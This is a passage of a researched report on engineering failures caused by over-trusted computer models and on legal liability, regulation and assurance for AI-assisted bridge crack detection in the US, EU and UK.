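The roof of the Hartford Civic Center in Connecticut collapsed under snow early on 18 January 1978, about six hours after 5,000 people had watched a basketball game beneath it. The roof was a space frame, a three-dimensional lattice of steel bars, about 90 by 110 metres. The designers based the roof on an extensive computer analysis, but applied the roof loads to a simplified model of the frame. ASCE (2020) reports that the analysis therefore missed weaknesses in some areas, and that some bars in the top layer were overloaded by more than 800 per cent.

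Those bars were in compression, so they could buckle. The load at which a slender bar buckles is:

P = π²EI / L²

E is the stiffness of the steel, I depends on the shape of the bar's cross-section, and L is the length between braced points. A brace halfway along the bar halves L, so the bar can carry four times the load before it buckles. Diagonals braced the top bars in the interior of the roof, but according to Penn State's *Hartford Civic Center*, nothing stopped the bars along the edges from bending out of plane. A model that treated those bars as braced at the middle would calculate a buckling load four times the correct value.

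The engineers had evidence against their computer analysis about five years before the collapse. During construction in 1972 and 1973, the inspection agency told them that the roof was sagging too much, according to UNC Charlotte. It had sagged twice as far as the analysis predicted. As long as steel springs back when unloaded, its sag is proportional to the load and inversely proportional to the stiffness. If the measurements were right, the roof was about twice as heavy as the designers had assumed, half as stiff, or some combination of the two. Any of these was a good reason to recheck the model.

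Martin and Delatte (2001), in *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse*, conclude that the engineers ignored this warning largely because they were overconfident in the computer results. Members of the public later complained that the roof was visibly sagging. According to Engineers Ireland's *Hartford stadium collapse*, the city raised this with the designers, who again defended their design. The snow on the night of the collapse was only half the design load. Lev Zetlin Associates, the firm that investigated, concluded that the roof had begun to fail as soon as it was complete.

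The city relied on the people who had the most reason to believe the model, although it could have closed the arena or hired another engineer to check the roof.

Software that learns a structure's normal behaviour from sensor readings might not have helped. If someone had installed it when the roof was finished, it would have learned from a roof that was already failing and treated the excessive sag as normal. Engineers would have needed to compare the readings with the original prediction.

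### The Sleipner A platform

In August 1991, the concrete base of the Sleipner A gas platform sank in a Norwegian fjord while its builders were letting in water to lower it. The base had 24 cells, each 12 metres across. Where the cells met, their walls enclosed triangular spaces called tricells, which filled with seawater. The water pressure on a tricell wall at a depth of 65 metres is:

p = ρgh = 1,025 × 9.81 × 65 ≈ 650,000 pascals

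At a depth of 65 metres, the water pressed on every square metre with the weight of nearly 67 tonnes. The designers had calculated the effect of this pressure on the walls with a well-known finite-element program. According to SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, an inaccurate model of the tricell underestimated the shear stress by 47 per cent, so the real stress was almost 1.9 times the calculated one. After the accident, a more careful analysis predicted that the wall would fail at 62 metres, close to the actual depth of 65.

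Ivar (1997), also of SINTEF, blames two simultaneous errors, the inaccurate analysis and an unfortunate arrangement of the reinforcement. The errors were connected. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Failure of an Offshore Platform* explains that the wall that failed had no stirrups, the steel links that help concrete resist shear, because the analysis had underestimated the load effect so badly. The tricell could have withstood about 20 metres more water if the stirrups had continued further up the wall, or if certain other bars had been half a metre longer.

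A rough hand calculation could have contradicted the computer model at Sleipner before the base was in deep water, just as a measurement contradicted the one at Hartford. If a tricell wall spans 4 metres between its supports, a strip one metre high carries about 2.6 meganewtons at a depth of 65 metres, so each end must resist about 1.3. A finite-element result 47 per cent too low would be about 0.7. The hand calculation leaves out many details, but a checker would see from a difference this large that something was wrong.

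Design checkers could have stopped the work, but none caught the error in time. Ivar's recommendations include teaching more basic structural mechanics, coordinating early calculations better with the full model, and adding automatic warnings to commercial software. The analysis solved its equations inaccurately, which is a verification failure, while the Hartford model failed at validation because it didn't represent the real roof.

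The evidence for the cause is strong. Norwegian Contractors, which built the base, investigated the loss and reached the same main conclusion as another group. It then commissioned full-scale tests of eight sections, which confirmed the cause, according to Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018). Two months after the sinking, Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991) reported that the owner, Statoil, also attributed the loss to design errors.

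### The Florida International University bridge

On 15 March 2018, the 53-metre main span of an unfinished concrete footbridge fell onto a road in Miami, killing one worker and five people in vehicles. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the collapse to a joint at the north end, where a diagonal and a vertical member met the deck. The bridge's own weight pushed this joint towards the end of the deck.

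NTSB's *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street, Miami, Florida, March 15, 2018* (2019) shows that the designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, had conflicting results from its computer models. The two models it used to design the joint gave a sliding force below 4,400 kilonewtons, while another, of the completed bridge, gave about 8,900. After the collapse, four Federal Highway Administration models gave between 8,000 and 8,200. Investigators could not determine why FIGG designed the joint for about half the right force when it had a result close to the right answer.

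FIGG also overestimated the joint's strength. With the values it used, the formula was:

R = 0.9 × (A × f + N)

A is the area of steel crossing the joint, f is the stress at which that steel yields, and N is the force pressing the joint against the deck. Engineers usually multiply a structure's weight by 1.25 to be cautious, but here the extra weight increases N and makes the joint look stronger. The Federal Highway Administration recommends multiplying by 0.9 instead. FIGG used 1.25, which made the contribution from weight 39 per cent larger than it would have been with 0.9. The joint had 31 square centimetres of steel across it and needed another 84. Software that applied the usual factor everywhere would make the same mistake.

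Florida's rules required another firm to verify the design independently. FIGG planned to use one of its own offices until the state transportation department said this wasn't allowed. The engineering firm Louis Berger offered to do the review for $110,000 in ten weeks, then agreed to do it for $61,000 in seven, with no change to the written scope of work.

Louis Berger's engineer used different software but analysed only the finished bridge. He left out the stages of construction and the joints, including the one that failed, so using a second program gave no protection against that failure. He told investigators that he had suggested analysing the joints but that the budget and time did not allow it. The firm still certified that it had verified the plans. It had never qualified for this type of work, but the state's website had mistakenly listed it as qualified.

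The bridge cracked loudly on 24 February, when workers removed its temporary supports. The cracks grew after a crew moved the span into place on 10 March and released the tension in steel rods inside the diagonal. On 12 March, the contractor, MCM, sent FIGG photographs and said some cracks were large and concerning. FIGG replied the next day that the cracks were not a safety issue. Cracks up to 0.4 millimetres wide are often acceptable in reinforced concrete, but the NTSB says these cracks were more than 40 times that width.

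FIGG recommended tightening the rods again to return the bridge to its earlier condition. The specialist firm hired to do this wrote that the designer should analyse the bridge first. MCM replied that FIGG had already confirmed the cracks were safe. At a meeting on the morning of the collapse, FIGG's lead engineer said the cracks looked worse in person than in photographs, but still saw no safety concern. The inspection firm, Bolton, Perez and Associates, says it asked for a review of the repair before work began.

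Tightening the rods made matters worse because the diagonal sloped at about 32 degrees, so it pushed the joint outwards with 1.6 units of force (1 / tan 32°) for every unit pressing the joint down onto the deck. The bridge collapsed just after the crew finished, while six lanes beneath it were open to traffic.

The university could have suspended the work, and the transportation department could have closed the road. The inspection firm lacked the authority to act alone but could have acted with them. All of them knew about the cracks and attended the meeting, but no one challenged FIGG's reassurance in time to stop the repair. They deferred to an engineer much as an inspector might defer to software.

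### The Interstate 40 bridge at Memphis

On 11 May 2021, inspectors examining the hanger cables of the Interstate 40 bridge over the Mississippi found a fracture in one of its main steel tension members. A contractor called 911, and authorities closed the bridge within hours. The closure lasted almost three months and repairs cost about $10 million, according to UALR Public Radio's *How authorities missed the flaw that nearly brought down the I-40 bridge* (2022). WREG, a Memphis television station, says nearly 40,000 vehicles a day used the bridge.

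*I-40 Hernando deSoto Bridge Fracture Investigation* (Santosuosso, McGormley and colleagues, 2021) found that the damage began when the steel was made, before the bridge opened in about 1973. Two weld repairs on the inner face of a steel plate 35 millimetres thick caused hydrogen cracks, which can form when hydrogen enters a weld as it is made. The cracks were 171 and 203 millimetres long, and the deeper one went 33 millimetres into the plate.

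An ultrasonic test in 1982 recorded a small, acceptable defect in the same weld but missed both large cracks. The cracks stayed the same size for years. The steel then fractured in three stages, and the crack was visible from outside only after the second.

A kayaker's photograph from 2016 appears to show the crack, and drone video from a 2019 inspection clearly shows it. By then it was about 60 centimetres long, far longer than any crack in the Purdue trial. Inspectors in that trial, working at arm's length, found about nine in ten of the longest cracks. If inspectors had examined the plate closely once a year from 2016 to 2020, with an independent 90 per cent chance of finding the crack each time, the chance of missing it all five times would have been 1 in 100,000. Most likely, either nobody looked closely enough at that spot or the crack's position hid it every time.

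The inspectors and their managers could have acted on this evidence years earlier. Michael Baker International, whose 2019 inspection produced the video, found the fracture in 2021. Crack-detection software might have flagged the frame showing the fracture, but someone would still have had to check it.

The Arkansas Department of Transportation fired an inspector who had missed the crack, according to The Independent. Equipment World's *Inspection Failure* reports that the department's own review also called for reorganising the inspection programme under new management. The review also recommended having a registered engineer on site when complex and major bridges are inspected, according to WREG. These recommendations imply that the problem went beyond one inspector.

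### Software errors and ordinary oversight

Only the Hartford and Sleipner failures happened because engineers trusted a wrong computer model. The Miami bridge is a mixed case, because one model gave a reasonable answer but the designers chose lower ones. In Miami, the inadequate review and the decision to keep the road open were ordinary oversight failures, as were the missed inspections at Memphis, and better software might not have prevented them.

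A more recent investigation, NTSB (2024), found similar failures at a bridge in Pennsylvania. Inspectors had not followed federal guidance and had missed some of the members whose fracture could bring the bridge down. Calculations of how much traffic it could carry were inaccurate, and city, state and federal authorities had not supervised the inspections properly.

A finding about the cause of a failure doesn't settle who is liable. The NTSB named FIGG's calculation errors as the probable cause in Miami and criticised five organisations for not stopping work or closing the road. But its rules prevent it from assigning blame, and federal law bars its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The technical findings at Hartford and Sleipner, which pointed to errors in the design analysis, don't settle liability either.

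### Hindsight and missing counts

Four cases chosen because something went badly wrong can't show how often engineers trust software too much. Nobody has counted how many wrong models engineers corrected after a hand calculation, or how many cracks inspectors found in time. CROSS collects some of these near misses, but reporting is voluntary, so its totals can't provide a rate either.

Knowing the outcome also makes a warning look clearer than it was. Suppose that one structure in 1,000 has a dangerous design error, and that 90 per cent of these structures sag or crack unexpectedly during construction, as do 2 per cent of sound ones. Among 100,000 structures, 90 dangerous ones and 1,998 sound ones would show a warning. An engineer who dismissed every warning would be right 96 per cent of the time.

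That record could easily make the engineer overconfident. But a structure with a warning would still have a 4.3 per cent chance of a dangerous error, 43 times the average. That risk easily justifies redoing the calculation and keeping people out from under the structure until it is done.

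## Who answers for the result: law, licensing and contracts

When an inspector and the software both miss a crack, the law can usually hold someone responsible. That is normally the inspector, the engineering firm or the owner of the structure, and less often the company that made the software. But whoever is held responsible may have had too little time to study the photographs, or no way of knowing how often the software misses cracks. Engineers and philosophers disagree about whether this leaves a gap in responsibility.

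In a hypothetical case, an American city owns a steel bridge and hires an engineering firm for a routine inspection. A drone photographs the girders, software marks possible cracks, and the firm's team leader opens only the marked photographs. The software has missed a 50-millimetre crack in one girder. A year later that girder breaks, and the deck above it drops and injures a driver.

### The team leader

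Federal rules make one person on the site answerable for a bridge inspection. In the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, *§ 650.305 Definitions* makes the team leader responsible for planning, preparing, performing and reporting the inspection, and the report names the team leader. *§ 650.313 Inspection procedures* requires the team leader to be at the bridge and actively participate at all times. The Federal Highway Administration applies the same rule when a drone assists, according to ENR, a construction magazine.

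The rules don't define active participation. They date an inspection by the day the fieldwork ends, but software may analyse the photographs in an office days later. The team leader in the invented case could have stood beside the drone pilot all day and still deferred to the software that evening. Responsibility for the report continues after the fieldwork, but the requirement to be present doesn't oblige anyone to look at the photographs.

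Samsami searched the full text of the regulation and found no mention of artificial intelligence, automation or drones. She concludes that American rules constrain this software only through what a qualified person must do. She is right about the regulation, although it permits "advanced technologies" listed in the federal inspectors' manual. Federal guidance goes further. FHWA's *Questions and Answers on the National Bridge Inspection Standards* (2023) allows proven technology to "supplement but not supplant" inspectors and their methods. It also advises inspectors on a routine inspection to view every area of each member in enough detail to identify defects. The guidance isn't binding, but a lawyer could cite it against a team leader who left most of the photographs unopened.

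After a 2018 evaluation of sonar, FHWA accepted underwater imaging in place of divers for the first and broadest level of an underwater inspection. Divers must still do the second level, because sonar had not been shown to detect some smaller defects. FHWA could accept crack detectors in the same way, one task at a time.

If the injured driver sues for negligence, the court will normally ask whether the team leader took the care expected of a competent inspector. Leaving thousands of photographs unopened may well be negligent, but missing a crack is not enough on its own, because careful inspectors miss many. The driver must usually also show that a careful search would probably have found the crack. An inspector has a 62 per cent chance of finding a 50-millimetre crack on the Purdue curve, which would help the driver. The chance falls to 47 per cent for a 20-millimetre crack, so the firm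 could reply that a careful inspector would probably have missed it too.

Courts consider the particular crack and the available evidence, not just an average curve, and the Purdue inspectors were working at arm's length. Still, the example shows a weakness in relying on lawsuits to keep inspectors careful. An inspector who habitually defers will miss more short cracks across many bridges, but an injured person may be unable to prove that deference caused the inspector to miss a particular crack.

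The defence is weaker when the rules require a hands-on inspection, as they do for a steel tension member whose failure could bring down the bridge. An inspector who studies only drone photographs of such a member has broken the rule, whatever the software found. The team leader may also face consequences outside court. Each state must keep a registry of its certified inspectors and record any adverse action affecting their good standing.

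### The firm, the city and the state

Employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work, so the driver would probably sue the firm as well as the team leader. The firm may also be liable for its own negligence, because it chose the software and decided how many hours the team leader could charge for reviewing photographs. If it allowed eight hours for 6,000 photographs, the team leader could have spent ten seconds each on at most 2,880 of them.

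The city still owns the bridge, and hiring a consultant isn't enough to fulfill its duties. But under the federal inspection rules, the state has final responsibility for public highway bridges within its borders, except those owned by federal agencies or tribes. A state may delegate inspection functions to a city, and a consultant may perform them, but FHWA says the state remains fully responsible. If the city's inspections broke the standards, FHWA could take action against the state.

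The state must also employ a programme manager, rather than hire a consultant, to take overall responsibility for bridge inspection. The manager's job includes quality assurance, which generally includes having an independent team reinspect a sample of bridges. A second team that searched the steel without seeing the first team's report might have found the crack in time, but only if the sample included this bridge.

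Despite these duties, the driver may collect little or nothing in damages from the city or the state. American states often limit lawsuits against public bodies, especially over how those bodies spend money or set policy.

### Responsible charge

Engineers are also subject to licensing law, which is separate from these inspection rules. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) publishes a model law that states can adapt. As Samsami summarises, an engineer in responsible charge must have full professional knowledge of the work and control over it, and be able to answer questions about the decisions made. The model law does not mention AI.

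In the hypothetical case, the doctrine may not apply to the team leader, who doesn't have to be an engineer, but it does apply to the engineer who calculates how much traffic the bridge can carry. That engineer can explain every line of the calculation, which relied on a report that the girder was sound. But they can't say why nobody found the crack unless they know which photographs the team leader examined and what the software could detect.

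A state licensing board can discipline an engineer who signed work without the necessary knowledge or control, even if nobody was hurt. Samsami therefore sees a legal risk in any use of AI that leaves an engineer unable to answer for a decision, even where no rule about AI applies.

Professional societies agree that an engineer must stay responsible, but differ on the responsibility of software developers. ASCE's *Policy Statement 573* (2024) holds that AI "cannot be held accountable" and cannot replace the judgement of a licensed engineer. It is policy, not law, and sets no minimum amount of checking. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) wants people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI with a direct impact on public safety to meet the same standards as licensed engineers. If states adopted this position, someone at the software company might have to answer for the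 decision to sell a detector for use on steel bridges.

### Licences, caps and insurance

Contracts can shift most of the cost of an accident away from a software maker, even if a court finds the maker partly at fault. Standard software terms may exclude consequential losses, limit the maker's liability to the subscription fees, and deny that the product is fit for safety-critical construction, according to an article in AWCI Construction Dimensions (2026) republished by the law firm Bracewell. The American Institute of Architects' standard contracts have no provisions on liability for AI.

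Suppose a court orders the engineering firm to pay $4 million for the driver's injuries and the damage to the bridge. The firm's insurance covers up to $2 million. The firm pays $30,000 a year for the software, and the licence limits the maker's liability to one year's fees. The table shows who pays, assuming the maker was enough at fault to owe the full $30,000 and the firm uses this money for losses its insurance doesn't cover.

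| Contract and insurance terms | Software maker | Insurer | Engineering firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licence | $30,000 | $2,000,000 | $1,970,000 |
| Maker's limit raised to $1 million | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Ordinary licence, insurance excludes AI | $30,000 | $0 | $3,970,000 |

Under the ordinary licence, the maker pays less than 1 per cent of the loss. If the firm has only $500,000 of its own to contribute, the driver and the city bear the remaining $1.47 million. A higher liability limit helps only if the maker can pay, so AWCI Construction Dimensions recommends that contractors also require makers to carry enough insurance.

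The firm's own insurance may not clearly cover the accident either. Its general, professional and cyber policies might each cover part of a loss involving AI, but insurers did not write them with construction AI in mind. When a faulty software output leads to an injury, the insurers may dispute whether the cause was a professional error or a technology failure.

The driver never agreed to the licence, so its limit normally doesn't restrict the driver's claim against the maker. But the driver would have to prove that claim, and the best evidence may be on the maker's servers. Bracewell's lawyers expect disputes over alert histories, updates and records of whether a person overrode the software, some of which a company may not keep automatically. They advise contractors to require that these records be kept. Without the exact version of the program and the original photographs, both sides may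 be unable to reproduce the miss.

They also recommend a clause stating that AI output only supplements human judgement. It reminds the firm to check the output, but also gives the maker a ready defence if the team leader didn't check it. A fairer contract would also state what the maker must disclose about the detector's misses and how many hours the firm must allow for review.

### How the EU classifies these tools

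The main duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. Under the 2026 amendment, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I. Samsami applies the Act to the five programs in her hypothetical bridge repair.

| Program's function | Samsami's classification |
|---|---|
| Reviewing specifications | Transparency duties only |
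| Assessing structural condition from images | Outside the high-risk list |
| Allocating workers and scoring subcontractors | High-risk, with no exemption |
| Monitoring site safety | High-risk, and possibly prohibited if it infers fatigue |
| Forecasting cost and schedule | No duty under the laws she reviewed |

Annex III covers safety components used to manage and operate critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. Samsami points out that this list does not include bridges, buildings or inspection. Her reading fits the wording when a program marks cracks in photographs and an inspector does the rest.

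It is less certain for monitoring software that controls traffic. A program that closes a bridge when strain sensors show dangerous readings is helping to manage traffic, and people could die if it fails to close the road. A recital of the Act, one of the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret it, gives systems for monitoring water pressure as an example of a safety component in critical infrastructure. A monitor on a water main or a dam that supplies drinking water might therefore also qualify. The classification depends on the maker's intended purpose, so two programs with the same neural network can be classified differently.

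An AI system can also qualify as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, or is itself such a product, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. As adopted in 2024, the annex included laws on lifts and pressure equipment but not the regulation on construction products. A crack detector on an office computer is not a safety component of a lift or of the drone that took its photographs. Software that stops an excavator when somebody walks behind it might qualify. The 2026 amendment also changed the EU's machinery regulation, so the software's maker would have to check the current versions of both laws.

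Samsami has good grounds to class software that allocates work according to people's behaviour as high-risk. Annex III lists such uses, and the Act allows no exemption for a system that profiles individuals. But she goes too far in treating every subcontractor score as high-risk. Profiling in EU law means evaluating a natural person, so scoring a large company would not normally count, though scoring a self-employed welder could. A camera that only counts missing helmets, without linking them to individuals, is also harder to classify than one that builds a record of each worker.

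Her doubt about fatigue detection seems mostly unnecessary. The Act bans software that infers workers' emotions except for medical or safety reasons, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. But another recital excludes physical states such as pain or fatigue from emotions, and mentions detecting tired drivers to prevent accidents. That exclusion would not cover a system that claimed to measure an excavator driver's mood.

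The maker of high-risk software must design it so that the people overseeing it can stay aware of automation bias. Oddly, the classification will impose this duty on makers of work-allocation software but not on makers of ordinary crack detectors, even though an inspector who defers to a detector could leave a dangerously cracked structure in use.

### Product liability from December 2026

The maker of a crack detector outside the high-risk list can still face claims under the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853). The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly includes software, whether a customer installs it or uses it online. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless.

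If the bridge in the invented case stood in the EU, the driver could claim compensation from the software maker for injuries. The city could not use the directive to recover the cost of repairing the bridge, because only natural persons can claim under it, and it excludes damage to property used solely for professional purposes. The inspection is a service, so any claim against the team leader or the firm for a careless inspection would depend on national law.

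The hardest question would be whether the detector was defective. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A maker who disclosed that the detector misses 10 per cent of cracks could argue that one miss is no defect, particularly if the instructions told the inspector to search every photograph. The driver could reply that courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, and that experiments have shown for years that people stop searching when software guides their attention. No court appears to have decided this for structural inspection, and the answer may depend on how the maker advertised the product. A company that promised to cut inspection time by 80 per cent would struggle to argue that it expected inspectors to search every photograph.

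Other parts of the directive would help the driver. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence if the driver's claim is plausible, and must presume a defect if the maker does not comply. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the driver shows that the defect or link is likely. The team leader's failure to check the photographs would not reduce what the maker owes the driver, although national law may allow the maker to recover part of the money from the firm. The maker also could not use its contract to exclude its liability to the driver.

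An inspection firm that changes the software could become liable as a manufacturer. The directive treats a business as the manufacturer of a modified product if the business substantially modified it outside the original maker's control and then supplied it or put it into service. A firm that retrained a detector on its own photographs might meet this test if the retraining changed the product's performance or risks enough. The firm would then be strictly liable for the software, in addition to its ordinary liability for the inspection.

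### Duty holders and surveyors in the UK

The Building Safety Act 2022 gives duties to the people who control tall residential buildings in England. Its rules for occupied buildings cover those with two or more homes that are at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. An "accountable person", often the freeholder or a management company, must assess the risks of structural failure and the spread of fire, and take all reasonable steps to prevent and limit them. If there is more than one, one of them is the principal accountable person, who must prepare a safety case report explaining how they manage these risks.

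An accountable person can hire an engineer and a drone firm but keeps the legal duties. If the drone software misses a crack in a concrete balcony, the accountable person would have to show that relying on the clean report was reasonable. That would be difficult if they had never asked whether anyone examined the photographs the software left unmarked. Breaking some of these duties is a criminal offence when it puts people at significant risk of death or serious injury.

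Other duty holders are responsible during design and construction. Under regulations that followed the Act, clients must appoint competent people, and a principal designer must coordinate the design work so that the finished building will comply with the building regulations. A principal contractor has a similar role for construction. These duties apply to most building work, not just tall blocks. The regime does not cover bridge inspection, so AI-assisted bridge inspections fall mainly under highway, contract, negligence and general safety law.

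British product liability law dates from 1987, and it is unclear whether it covers software supplied on its own. For work completed since June 2022, people have 15 years to sue over a newly built home that is unfit to live in, and an AI company may delete its records long before then. A designer who used AI to check the structure would need to keep the inputs, outputs and program version for at least 15 years.

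Chartered surveyors have a more specific professional duty. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors' standard, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice*, became mandatory for its members and regulated firms worldwide on 9 March 2026. It requires them to keep a register of AI risks and to record in writing whether they consider an AI output reliable when it materially affects their service. They must also tell clients in advance when they intend to use AI for such work. Unlike ASCE's policy statement, the standard can support disciplinary action. But Samsami finds that it does not specify what the risk register should contain, and a surveyor can record that an output seems reliable without measuring what the software missed.

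### Whether a licensed signature is enough

Professional bodies argue, with good reason, that one qualified person should remain responsible. Clients and the public then know whom to hold to account, and that person has a strong reason to check the work. A licensed engineer can also refuse to sign. If each company could blame another's software, nobody might feel obliged to stop a dangerous project. The Construction Index, a British trade publication, says that "the computer told us to do it" will be no defence in court.

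The main weakness in this argument is that a signature identifies who must answer if a crack was missed, but does not show that anyone was able to find it. This could become a bigger problem if, as Prevatt fears, young engineers get fewer chances to develop judgement. Firms may keep producing drawings and reports while their engineers learn less. The profession would still be responsible for public safety, but fewer engineers would be able to recognise an unusual failure.

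The European Construction Industry Federation (FIEC) opposes new layers of liability where governments enforce existing law. Samsami reports that this position depends on companies documenting their use of AI and on human experts being able to audit and trace it. There is a reasonable case for the position, because the owner, the designer and the contractor already have duties to build and maintain safely, and overlapping rules could raise insurance costs without helping inspectors find more defects.

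But existing law can leave contractors with losses caused by software they did not design and cannot inspect, so FIEC's own members could benefit if software makers took on some additional liability. FIEC's condition that experts be able to trace the use of AI also depends on records that the maker may hold. A rule requiring companies to keep and disclose those records would meet part of that condition, though FIEC might still see it as a new burden.

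Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies expect, and that requiring it makes faulty algorithms seem safer than they are. He thinks a public body should have to justify using an algorithm before it does so, and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works.

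Bridge inspectors have advantages over many officials who review an algorithm's advice. They are trained in the physical problem and can scrape off paint or get closer to a suspect weld. A licensed engineer can also refuse a job that allows too little time for review. But the experiments on reliance described earlier give little reason to assume that training alone prevents deference. Green's argument applies most strongly when an owner pays for a few hours of review and then treats the signature as proof that somebody checked everything.

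### Blame and control

In her 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame despite having had limited control over it, which protects the technology's reputation. She calls the operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car designed to absorb the force of a crash. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

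The team leader in the invented case might be a moral crumple zone, but the accident alone doesn't prove it. Several people made decisions that affected whether anyone would find the crack.

| Decision | Who usually controlled it |
|---|---|
| Which cracks the software learned from | Software maker |
| The score at which the software marked a crack | Software maker or engineering firm |
| How close the drone flew | Drone operator and engineering firm |
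| How much time the team leader had | Engineering firm, and the city through its fee |
| Whether to open the unmarked photographs | Team leader, within the time allowed |
| Whether to sign the report | Team leader |

If the team leader had 40 hours to study 6,000 photographs and chose to skip most of them, it's fair to hold them mainly responsible. With eight hours, they could not have examined every photograph, but they could have reported which ones they had not seen. If the firm had also hidden the detector's known miss rate from them, their employer had most of the control. Under the law, the same team leader might be named and the same firm might have to pay in all three cases. A judge deciding on damages or a licensing board deciding on a penalty should still treat the cases differently.

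Plevris and Hosamo (2025), in *Responsible AI in structural engineering*, describe similar conflicts, including one over accountability for AI that monitors a structure. Their eight cases help identify decisions that a contract should cover, but because they are all fictional, they can't show how often engineers take the blame for software or how courts divide that blame.

### Do responsibility gaps exist?

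Philosophers have debated a deeper version of this problem for more than twenty years. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argues that people can be responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can know enough about it and have enough control over it. A machine that learns can act in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict. Matthias concludes that it may then be unjust to hold either responsible, and that society must either give up such machines or accept that sometimes no one is responsible for what they do.

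His argument is strongest for a program that keeps learning after it is sold. A monitoring system that adjusts to every new sensor reading could drift until it classifies a bridge's slow failure as normal, though nobody chose that result. The argument is weaker for a detector whose parameters are fixed before sale. Its developers may be unable to predict which crack it will miss next, but they can test it and learn, for example, that it misses about one in ten. Engineers are often responsible for risks they understand only as rates. For instance, a designer can't predict which steel bar will be weak but must still allow for weak bars.

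In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard rejects the idea of a special gap. He argues that people hold one another responsible in several ways, and that these practices can adapt to new technology. People may ask someone to explain a decision, criticise the character or values it reveals, or demand that someone accept the consequences. If one of these doesn't fit a case involving AI, another still may. For the missed crack, the team leader could explain why they skipped the photographs, the firm could pay compensation, and the maker could correct the detector.

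This is a good reply to the claim that nobody could be responsible. It is a weaker reply to Green and Elish, who worry that institutions give responsibility to the wrong person or expect too much of the person who has it. The accountability gap in the earlier façade example can exist even when the law is clear about who must answer.

Tigard's approach also depends on getting an explanation from whoever can give one. The team leader can explain why nobody opened the photographs, but only the maker has the training data and test results needed to investigate why the network scored a cracked girder as sound. An ordinary licence may not require the maker to share them.

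## What assurance would require

Assurance is evidence and argument, which outsiders can check, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a crack detector, the evidence has to cover both what the software misses and what inspectors miss when they use it. The most useful assurance models come from other industries, and they cover how to test software much better than how to test the people who use it.

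Nuclear operators in Europe use a process called qualification to show that ultrasound and other non-destructive tests, which examine a part without damaging it, can find the defects that matter. The *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026), published by the European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ), describes the process. Qualification combines a written technical justification, based on physics, experiments and past inspections, with trials on test pieces containing known defects. ENIQ considers the principles equally applicable outside nuclear plants, but its document is guidance rather than a code. ENIQ's companion guide, *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021), covers machine-learning software that analyses the test data.

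*Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (2023), published by the classification society DNV, offers a framework that covers the whole life of a system. Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS, a method for building a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe in a particular setting. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method's six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment.

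### A stated use

An assessor first needs to know what the tool is for. Before a qualification starts, ENIQ requires a description of the component, its surface and access, the types and sizes of defect, the detection rate needed and any limit on inspection time. For a crack detector, the description would also have to cover the camera, the distance and the lighting. Kompanets and colleagues' three-metre limit, for example, applies to one camera, and a wider lens would need a shorter limit.

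Paterson and colleagues ask developers to list the conditions that could affect performance and how far each may vary. Their example list, for a car that must recognise stop signs, includes rain, fog, glare, and signs that are damaged or partly hidden. A list for concrete bridges might include wet surfaces, deep shadow, graffiti and algae.

One of ENIQ's rules makes qualification impossible if nobody can specify the types and positions of the defects, which would greatly restrict what software can take over. Much of a routine bridge inspection doesn't meet this condition, because the inspector is also looking for problems that nobody predicted. A detector could qualify for fatigue cracks at welds but not for "damage" in general, so the inspector would still have to do the open-ended search, however well the detector performed.

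The stated use should also list what the tool must not decide. The Japanese proposal mentioned earlier, *Bridge Inspection Support Framework Incorporating Human Reliability*, does this. Its software only draws lines over possible cracks in photographs of a bridge deck and leaves the rest to the inspector. It doesn't estimate crack width, because that depends on where and how someone measures it, and Japanese practice treats the inspector's on-site measurement as official.

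These limits are sensible, but the software still influences which concrete gets a close look, even though it makes no formal decision. In the proposed procedure, inspectors look at the software's lines, choose where to focus, and then examine those places. The researchers describe this as a shift from exhaustive search to confirmation.

ENIQ sees a major difference between software that alerts a person who still analyses all the data and software that leaves the person to analyse only the suspicious areas. In the first case, the person remains responsible for the analysis. In the second, the software takes over responsibility for the rest of the data, so qualification must concentrate on whether it detects and locates defects. ENIQ concludes that even software meant as an independent second search needs qualification, because its results may influence the person.

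### Proof on structures the tool has not seen

The Japanese researchers tested their software on six images. It found 53 to 70 per cent of the crack pixels in each image, and 34 to 74 per cent of the pixels it marked were correct, allowing a position error of 0.3 millimetres. An inspector can still follow a crack with gaps in its outline. The researchers judged from the pictures that the software rarely missed whole cracks, but they give no count. Their training images came from eight bridges. They kept the six test images out of training, but the paper doesn't say whether those images showed different bridges.

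An assessor needs a count of hits and misses on cracks of the stated size. Suppose an owner wants proof that a detector finds at least 90 per cent of 50-millimetre cracks. If its true rate were exactly 90 per cent, the chance of finding 29 out of 29 independent cracks would be:

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

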